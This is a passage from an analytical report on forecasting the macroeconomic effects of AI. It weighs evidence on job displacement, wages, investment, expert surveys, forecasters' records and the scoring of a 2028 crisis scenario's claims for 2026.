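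The null results do exclude job losses much larger than the reported time savings, such as mass layoffs by firms that expect AI to do far more than it currently does. But this assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to the exposure measure. Across 22 broad occupation groups, Meng and Chen find that hours rise only about a quarter as steeply, although the estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, the groups being compared would differ much less in their actual use of AI, the upper bound on *q* would be about 1.7, and the study could fail to detect job losses several times larger than the time savings.

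The interval is also wide enough that such a study would often miss real displacement. Its width implies a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the 4.6% relative fall expected under full conversion is only 1.4 standard errors. A conventional significance test would miss a true fall of that size about 70% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that employers have turned all the saved time into job cuts, with no displacement as the only alternative. The study finds nothing 70% of the time if the displacement is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a null result, the probability of displacement is

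(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14/0.90, or about 16%.

The belief has barely moved. A more precise study would move it much further:

| Starting belief | How often the study misses real displacement | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 42% | 86% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 94% |

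A second null result from the same household survey would add little, because it would share most of the first one's errors. Growth in AI use should help more. If time savings doubled, the relative fall under full conversion would be about 9%, and a study with the same standard error would detect it about 80% of the time. A null result could therefore be good evidence by 2028, though it is not in 2026.

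Meng and Chen disclose that they chose several details of their method, including which occupations to count, after seeing the results. The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is so small that other choices could reverse the finding for the Budget Lab comparison, but the broader point about low precision would still hold.

### Young workers

Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the same age group's employment in less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) calculated this in the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* from payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. The November 2025 version reported a 16% decline after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is largest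 where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers.

The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. They present their findings as early descriptive indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They also find no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

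Danish data can test more directly whether AI adoption is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of that, less than a quarter.

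Humlum and Vestergaard also rule out average effects larger than 2% on users' earnings and hours, even though many users reported large time savings. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some moved into better-paid occupations. For those workers, AI created new tasks without reducing total hours, as the reinstatement argument predicts.

The Danish study is limited because its data end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. It also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it could miss a firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI later. French data for a later period show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post, that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but so did terminations, and total employment at intensive users of AI did not differ from that at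 other firms. However, Meng and Chen cite American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring inside firms that had adopted AI.

Young workers in AI-exposed industries also lost ground in downturns before generative AI existed. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen sorted industries by AI exposure and found that young workers' employment in the exposed ones fell relative to other groups by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, compared with 16% recently. Employers may simply cut entry-level office hiring first whenever they become cautious.

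Unlike the earlier declines, the recent one did not come with a recession, and it is larger than Meng and Chen found in other periods without a downturn. Older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell in the earlier episodes, but it rose slightly this time. This pattern fits AI better than a general slump, though it also fits firms that hired too many people during the pandemic and kept the experienced ones.

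Studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed new graduates, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both could be right, because an accounting graduate who works in a café is employed but earns much less, and an average over all graduates can hide a problem in a few fields of study.

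The displacement-demand loop depends more on lost pay than on the unemployment rate, and the lost pay is small so far. If one million young people lacked jobs that would have paid $50,000 a year and earned nothing instead, the lost income would be $50 billion, less than 0.2% of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. If AI is causing the shortfall in jobs for young people, that shortfall matters to forecasters mainly as an early sign of what employers will do when AI can replace more experienced workers.

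### Pay, spending and the labour share

Employers can also pay exposed workers less instead of hiring fewer of them. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found adjustment in employment but not in base pay. Edlich and Slok find the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners, which is odd if AI mainly does professional work. They estimate that lost labour income is $28 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP, so even if they are right, the effect on total spending is tiny.

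Consumer spending has grown solidly in 2026, according to David Mericle of Goldman Sachs, whom Pringle quotes. How exposed it is to white-collar job losses depends on the share that comes from well-paid people, and estimates of that share differ widely. Moody's Analytics calculated that the top-earning 10% of households accounted for about 49% of consumer spending in mid-2025. In the official Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2023, the top-earning 20% accounted for only about 39%. If the top 10% cut their spending by 10%, total spending would fall by almost 5% on the Moody's estimate. On the survey's figures, it would fall by less than 4% even if the whole top 20% made the same cut. The survey probably misses some spending by the very rich, and Moody's infers spending from wealth data, so the truth may lie between the two. The memo's claim that white-collar workers account for three-quarters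 of discretionary spending is hard to check against either estimate, because many white-collar workers aren't high earners.

The labour share began falling long before AI was a plausible cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was above 60% in 2000, and much of the decline happened before 2012. In the memo it reaches 46% by June 2028, a further fall of nearly 8 points in less than three years. Another record low next year wouldn't prove the displacement loop, since the share was already setting record lows before firms used AI much.

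### Prices and output per hour

Current price data can't show much about the cost-deflation loop, because AI's savings are still small compared with ordinary inflation. If workers save 2.2% of their hours and pay makes up 60% of costs, firms' costs are about 1.3% lower than they would otherwise be. Even if firms passed on all of the savings, inflation would have been only about a third of a percentage point lower per year over almost four years. Inflation has moved by far more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

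Any price declines should appear first in heavily exposed services. If an accounting firm's staff saved 10% of their hours and the firm passed all the savings on to clients, its fees would fall by about 6%. Statisticians would struggle to measure even this drop, because accountants' work changes as routine tasks take less time, and many firms charge by the hour. The most informative test is probably to compare the prices of exposed services, such as tax preparation and legal work, with those of services that AI barely touches, such as haircuts. If exposed services don't become cheaper relative to the others as time savings grow, firms are probably keeping the savings as profit, or workers are spending the time on other tasks, as they did in Denmark.

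Output per hour is better measured but noisier. In the nonfarm business sector, it fell in the first quarter of 2025 and then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third. AI didn't cause most of that swing, because time savings of 2.2% since late 2022 could have added at most about 0.6 points a year, even if workers had turned all the saved time into extra output.

Job counts give a steadier picture. American employers added a net 3.7 million or so jobs between April 2023 and late 2026, on a base of roughly 155 million, or about 0.7% a year. If GDP grew by around 2.5% a year over that period, output per job rose by a little under 2% a year. That is a respectable rate but well within the range of ordinary decades, and any increase over the usual rate is far smaller than the extra 1.8 points a year that Furman thought would make governments rethink their forecasts.

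### Investment and the debt behind it

Investment is the only link in the cost-deflation loop that clearly stands out in the data. Citadel Securities puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion, or about 2% of American GDP. That is more than a rough upper estimate of the spending lost to displacement. If employers had turned all the reported time savings into job cuts, lost pay would be at most 1.3% of GDP, and at a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.9, workers would spend 1.2% of GDP less. Some of the investment money buys imported chips, and some would have gone into other projects, but AI's initial net effect on American spending is probably positive at present.

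The net effect could also reverse, because the workers' lost spending would continue year after year, while the investment lasts only as long as someone is willing to pay for it. Borrowing covers a growing share of that investment. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies had issued $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by mid-November and will borrow another $420 billion in 2027, according to Pringle, though some of this debt may refinance older loans.

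Some of the money also circulates among a few technology companies, which invest in one another and then buy one another's products. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned about these deals in November. The IMF puts this financing at more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. These deals make it hard to tell how much demand comes from ordinary customers. A forecaster who treats rising sales at AI companies as evidence for the cost-deflation loop may therefore be counting the same investment twice.

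### Downturns that speed up automation

The memo does not estimate how many more jobs firms automate when their sales fall. The best evidence that the number is above zero comes from research on past recessions. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation. Between 1990 and 2017, 88% of the decline in the share of Americans who held such jobs occurred during recessions or in the months just before or after them, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). The three recessions themselves lasted 34 months in total, about a tenth of the period.

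Firms have several reasons to automate in a slump. Managers who must cut costs anyway find it easier to reorganise, and idle staff have less work to interrupt. When sales recover, the firm can grow without rehiring. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, thinks the adjustment of jobs to AI has "barely begun" and probably won't come until a downturn does. The dot-com recession of 2001 was one of the mildest on record for GDP, but employers kept shedding jobs until summer 2003.

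This is weaker evidence for the loop gain than it looks. Recessions also destroy factory and construction jobs that no machine takes over, and some of the routine jobs moved abroad. More importantly, a recession may bring forward automation that would have happened a few years later. In that case, the recession strengthens the loop for a year or two, but the total number of automated jobs ends up about the same. The short-run effect then matters for a forecast about a specific date such as June 2028, but matters little for one about 2035.

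AI may also differ from earlier machines. A firm with falling sales may have less money to invest, a reaction that Moosavihaghighi built into the American model. But a factory robot requires a large upfront payment, while a firm can rent an AI agent by the month and cancel if it disappoints. A credit squeeze is therefore less likely to stop firms from replacing people with AI than it was to stop them from buying robots. An AI bust could even lower the rent, as NPR points out, if competing suppliers cut prices to survive.

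### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

A possible trigger appeared in the autumn, when technology stocks fell. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The wider market held up better, with the S&P 500 still up 7% for the year in mid-November.

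Falling share prices affect the two loops in different ways. One is by reducing spending by well-off households, who own most shares. Suppose American households own $50 trillion of shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, a common rule of thumb. A 10% fall in the market would then lower spending by $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. That drop is more than five times the yearly loss of pay that Edlich and Slok attribute to AI, and it could happen without any automation.

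The other route is through investment, and it could be larger. AI companies that can't sell shares or bonds on good terms have to build less. S&P Global (2025) modelled a crash that begins with AI stocks and cuts the S&P 500 by more than half, with defaults at heavily indebted technology companies. In the results, the United States loses more than 2.5 million jobs but avoids a recession. This is hard to believe, because losing that many jobs would raise unemployment by up to 1.5 percentage points, and past American rises of that size have come with recessions. The scenario also appears to leave out any extra automation by firms under pressure, which would increase the job losses.

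So far the link from share prices to jobs hasn't appeared in the data. The Sahm rule indicator, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, was 0.00 in October. Pearce himself expects strong growth in 2027. But unemployment is a lagging indicator, and slow hiring makes the economy more fragile than a 4% unemployment rate suggests. When laid-off workers find new jobs quickly, a burst of layoffs barely raises unemployment. If Kaymak is right that people in exposed occupations now take longer to find work, the same layoffs would leave more of them unemployed, and for longer, than in 2022.

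## Expert forecasts and how such forecasts have scored

Today's data can't show how the economy would respond to AI that is far more capable and widely used, so forecasters also turn to what well-informed people expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting contests) and members of the public.

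The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from the two AI groups, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. About 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers to correct for experience and region.

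### Growth at three speeds of AI progress

Respondents read descriptions of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms don't have to be using it yet. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then made an overall forecast of the economy and conditional forecasts, which assume that a given scenario happens.

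| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Yearly growth 2025–29, overall | Yearly growth 2025–29, rapid | Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI company and policy experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 58% |

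The forecasts in the table are medians, so half of each group expected more and half less. The paper's summary gives growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario, which is the combined forecast of economists and AI experts for 2045–49. Economists alone expected 3.5%.

Even the overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025–29, which cluster around 2%. But it is barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, although the average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. Economists most often attributed the small increase to slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

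Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62%. For 2050, economists expect 58% overall, 59% if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios, around 10 million people, to AI, but warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the labour share to fall to 52% by 2030 and 45% by 2050. The memo's figure is 46% by 2028. The economists also forecast that real median household income in 2050 will be $100,000 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress. If they are right, workers will get a smaller share of an economy that grows enough to leave the typical household better off, which is the expected result when the cost-deflation loop is the stronger one.

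### The chance of falling output

For the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, respondents also gave a low and a high figure for growth, with a 10% chance that growth would fall below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's numbers and pooled the curves. In the economists' pooled forecast, the chance of average growth below zero over 2025–29 is about 5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. For 2045–49, the figures are about 7% and 4%. Taken literally, these figures imply that economists think rapid AI makes a long fall in output slightly less likely, but differences this small mean little in a sample of about 60.

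A five-year average can also be positive despite a severe slump. Suppose GDP grows 2.5% in 2025 and again in 2026, falls 3% in 2027 and 2% in 2028, then grows 3% in 2029. That recession would be worse than that of 2007–09, yet annual growth would average about 0.6% over the five years. An economist who gave the memo's crisis a 20% chance could therefore report a very low probability of negative growth in this survey.

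The unemployment question is more useful here. For early 2030, the median economist forecasts 5% unemployment overall and 6% in the rapid scenario. The one-in-ten bad case is 7.8% overall and 9.9% in the rapid scenario, which AI experts put at 10.8%. The memo's 10.2% is therefore roughly the bad case for rapid AI progress and well above the overall bad case. But the memo's figure is for June 2028, and a slump could come and largely pass before early 2030.

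Some of the risk of falling output also comes from causes unrelated to spending. One superforecaster, who put the chance of human extinction at 40% if artificial general intelligence arrives, entered −100% as the low figure for growth in 2045–49. Other respondents mentioned war, social unrest and an AI investment bubble. The pooled probability includes all these risks, not only that of a demand slump.

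None of the survey's questions about 2030 and 2050 separates weak demand from weak supply. Respondents forecast output, productivity, jobs, incomes and inequality, but not prices or consumer spending. In principle, a fall in output would point to weak demand if productivity surged and to weak supply if productivity also fell. But respondents forecast each quantity separately and never said how likely a given combination was, so their forecasts can't be used to tell the two apart.

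The economists' answers about policy are indirect evidence of whether they expect weak spending to hold back output. Karger and colleagues asked them what a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, would do to GDP growth up to 2030. If they expected weak spending to hold back output, they should have expected the payments to raise growth, at least in the rapid scenario. Their median answer was zero in both cases, which suggests that most of them think supply limits output over five years. The evidence is weak, though, because the tax takes back as much as the payments hand out. The economists also expected the policy to cut labour force participation by 2 percentage points, so a gain from higher spending could be cancelling a loss from fewer workers.

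### What the experts disagree about

If one economist forecasts growth of 2% and another 3%, they may expect different AI, or they may expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement matters by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled forecast, a measure of how spread out it is, into four parts. These are the results for growth in 2025–29:

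| Where the spread comes from | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given speed | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about how AI will affect the economy. Most of the spread in their forecasts, however, comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them.

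Economists' differing beliefs about the speed of AI progress explain little of the spread in their growth forecasts. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Economists expect growth to be about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so moving from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. The middle half of their overall forecasts spans 1 point, from 2% to 3%.

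The result depends on how Karger and colleagues set up the calculation. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two was likelier is counted as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small, because economists expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. With a gap that narrow, disagreement over the odds accounts for only about 2% of the total spread. Two people who both chose "rapid" may also have imagined different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think, based on the written explanations, that most respondents imagined something similar.

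Tom Cunningham, the economist whose island parable Imas used, had concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about AI, not economics. His conclusion and the survey's finding could both be right if they describe different people. Cunningham's comparison included technologists who expect AI far beyond anything in the survey's scenarios, while Karger and colleagues held AI progress fixed and asked about its effects.

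Forecasts of how much capable AI would raise growth differ widely. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by nearly 8% a year on average from 2025 to 2030. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI at least as capable, since it includes robots, but the median economist expects growth of 3.3% and puts the optimistic case at 5.5%. Different expectations about adoption explain only part of the gap. Economists think people would use generative AI in 24% of working hours by 2030 in the rapid scenario, twice the share of work that AI does in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. Yet they expect rapid progress to leave GDP only about 6.5% higher in 2030 than slow progress would, while the substantial scenario has GDP 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. An hour in which a person gets some help from AI may achieve much less than an hour of work done by AI alone, and forecasters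 who mix up the two can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The public's beliefs about AI, run through a model

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults five questions about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do alone, how much more productive it will make people, and how long workers will need to find new jobs. Anthropic's economists then fed the answers into the model by Korinek and colleagues to produce economic forecasts, which the survey had not asked for. The typical respondent's answers imply that GDP will be 10% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI and that unemployment will be around 5%. About 10% of respondents hold views close to the extreme scenario.

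An extra 10% over the five years that Karger and colleagues asked about would add 1.9 percentage points a year, bringing total growth to roughly 4%. Members of the public in their survey forecast 2.4%. The surveys were months apart, which could explain part of the gap. It also seems likely that people expect AI to be very capable but don't expect the economy to change much, perhaps because they haven't connected the two or because they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

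The survey can't show whether Americans expect a slump, because the economic half of each forecast comes from a model in which buyers always purchase everything the economy produces. Even a respondent who feared exactly the memo's chain of events would appear in the results as expecting GDP to rise.

### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

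| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
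| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | None by now | None by now |

Todd forecast higher scores on the two tests than most people did, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He thinks he missed partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise when AI improves steadily, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

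The errors in the table get smaller from top to bottom. Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by almost three decades, superforecasters' forecasts about revenue were off by about half a year, and most forecasters were right about the wider economy. So far, forecasters have been better at predicting how fast firms would use AI than what it could do, whereas in earlier waves of automation they were mostly better at predicting what machines could do.

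The table is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be, because the same few AI models produced almost all of these surprises. Forecasters who underestimated those models were bound to miss on mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd had also argued publicly for fast progress, so the result favors his view, although he counts his own misses and says his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

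### Recessions and market shocks

Forecasters who predicted slumps have a worse record than those who expected little change in GDP. The economist Prakash Loungani found that private forecasters predicted, a year ahead, only two of 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s. Private forecasters also raise false alarms. Mouynes (2026) points out in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* that most big banks expected an American recession in 2023 that never came.

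Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks that 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the IMF, had published over a decade. A second researcher scored each one independently. Only about 22 of them (16%) named the event that later moved markets, and only three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. Banks also forecast the S&P 500 badly. They expected gains in 2022, when shares fell 19%, and were too pessimistic about 2023, when shares rose 24%.

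The 16% is hard to interpret without knowing what a reasonable score would be. Someone has to decide afterwards which event moved markets, and an outlook that lists ten risks has ten chances to name it. Many of the events were probably close to unpredictable a year ahead. Mouynes also runs an advisory firm in the same field as some of the firms she graded. Her main complaint still holds, because most outlooks give neither odds nor deadlines, and without those nobody can judge how good the forecaster is.

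These records suggest that a forecaster should give little weight to a consensus that no recession is coming. Suppose recessions start in 15% of years, that most economists predict one in 10% of the years before a recession, and that they wrongly predict one in 5% of other years. When they predict no recession, the chance of one is

(0.15 × 0.90) / (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.95) = 0.135/0.943, or about 14%.

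Under these assumptions, a forecast of no recession lowers the probability of one by only one percentage point, and even a recession forecast from most economists raises it to only 26%. Oxford Economics' forecast of strong growth in 2027 and the survey's median of 2.5% are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a slump. A median forecast would rarely show a recession even if economists were good at judging the odds, because in most years a recession is not the most likely outcome.

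### From errors about AI to errors about the economy

Most forecasters expected too little from AI, but by a rough estimate from the survey, fully correcting economists' beliefs about AI would raise their growth forecast by less than a percentage point. Weighting their forecasts for the three scenarios by the average chance they gave each one produces 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. If they had been certain of rapid progress, the figure would be 3.3%. That difference is small next to the range of 1.2% to 5.5% that the median economist gives for the rapid scenario alone.

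The correction matters more for the risk of extreme outcomes. Moving to the rapid scenario raises the one-in-ten bad case for unemployment in 2030 from 7.8% to 9.9%, twice as much as it raises the median. It also raises the optimistic case for growth from 4% to 5.5%. A forecaster who learns that AI is improving faster than expected should therefore widen the range of outcomes at both ends, but has much less reason to switch from forecasting a boom to forecasting a slump, or the reverse, because faster AI strengthens the first step of both loops.

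Results from a second panel support the idea that experts revise their views of AI more readily than their views of the economy. This panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the first panel, but the overall growth forecast was again 2.5%. The growth forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0%, compared with 3.3% in the first panel. Because the two panels contained different people, the comparison can't prove that anyone changed their mind.

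Economists may be right to hold their forecasts steady. The last 18 months fit their view that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, but they would look much the same if large effects were only delayed, for example because firms wait for a downturn before they cut jobs. Karger and colleagues also caution that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which their survey displayed prominently. They acknowledge that the rapid scenario may not cover the fastest progress that people in the industry expect. Given the errors that Todd describes, forecasters shouldn't assume that "rapid" is the upper limit.

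Conditional forecasts help separate errors about AI from errors about economics, because in 2030 anyone can compare the forecasts for the scenario that came closest with what happened. But nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the other two scenarios. Using AI forecasters instead of people won't solve this soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

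## Scoring scenarios and turning them into probabilities

Anyone can compare a forecast of 3.3% growth with what happens. A scenario such as the 2028 memo has no stated probability, so readers assign their own, often without noticing. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a detailed story more likely than one with fewer details, although the added details make it less likely.

### Why detail persuades

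A US recession in 2027 that starts with AI layoffs at software companies can't be more probable than a US recession in 2027 with any cause. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, which is never more than the chance of A alone. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

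Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, coined the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a narrower event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Their best-known test described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

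Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, just as a memo explaining why ServiceNow's customers cancel their licences supplies a reason for layoffs.

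Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) object in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many people take "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case choosing the feminist bank teller is sensible. The wording of a question does affect the answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the narrower group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when the question was how many men out of 100. But the objection doesn't explain the Istanbul result, because those analysts gave numbers. Forecasters can use the wording effect by imagining 100 versions of the next two years and counting how many contain the whole scenario.

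Spelling out an event's parts also makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students what share of deaths come from natural causes. One group estimated 58%. Another judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its answers added up to 73%.

People similarly give too little probability to whatever a story leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people how often various problems stop a car from starting. Given a full diagram, people put 8% of cases under "all other problems". When the researchers deleted causes that had accounted for 39%, the "other" share should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. The memo has hardly anything about spending by people who gain from AI, so its readers probably give that possibility too little weight.

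### The case for leaving scenarios unscored

Scenario planners would say that this criticism misses the purpose of scenarios. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell, described that purpose in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). Before the oil shock of October 1973, his team had written a scenario in which exporting countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Managers who had worked through it could recognise the shock sooner. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right, which leads managers to trust them until the world changes. Planners in this tradition usually refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios, since managers would then prepare for the most likely one and forget the rest.

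Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, defends scenarios on psychological grounds. People are usually overconfident, so they give ranges that are too narrow. A vivid story makes an unlikely future feel possible, so a planner can use the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence. In his experiments, plausible scenarios tended to widen people's ranges.

The defence works best for a set of contrasting scenarios that a group discusses together, but most people who saw the 2028 memo read one story, and some of them traded on it. The evidence from Shell is anecdotal, as nobody has counted the scenarios that prepared companies for things that never happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that specialists who worked through detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan then gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was largest among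 the most open-minded specialists.

Climate scientists had a similar argument after the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000. Stephen Schneider complained that policymakers would guess the odds anyway, and do it worse than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped develop the scenarios, replied that methods for assigning probabilities to physical systems don't carry over to human choices. Schneider's point seems stronger for a scenario that investors and legislators will act on, though Grübler and Nakicenovic are right that the resulting probability is a judgement.

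Forecasters can therefore use a scenario to find links they hadn't thought of, then quantify those links. They can also score any claims in the scenario that have dates, without scoring the scenario as a whole.

### The memo's claims for 2026

CitriniResearch dated several economy-wide claims to 2026, and most of them are now checkable.

| Claim in the memo | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
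| S&P 500 near 8,000 by October | Record close of 7,822.72 on 6 October | Close |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Composite peaked near 27,600; Nasdaq 100 was near 31,280 | Depends on the index |
| GDP before inflation growing at a mid-to-high single-digit rate | Roughly 8% in the third quarter | Right |
| Real wages falling for most of the year | Pay up 3.0%, prices up 3.7% over the latest 12 months | Right direction, different cause |
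| A wave of AI layoffs from early 2026 | Layoff rate of 1% in October, near historic lows | Wrong |
| Job openings below 5.5 million in October | 7.7 million | Wrong |
| White-collar openings collapsing | Openings rose in finance and professional services in October | Wrong so far |
| Ten-year bond yield falling from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October | 5.07% on 3 December | Wrong direction so far |

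The share-price claim was good. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,900 just before the memo came out, so the memo implied a rise of some 1,100 points. The index had gained about five-sixths of that by the record close reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). The rally was also as narrow as the memo described. Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, found that fewer than half of the index's companies were trading above their average price of the previous 200 days.

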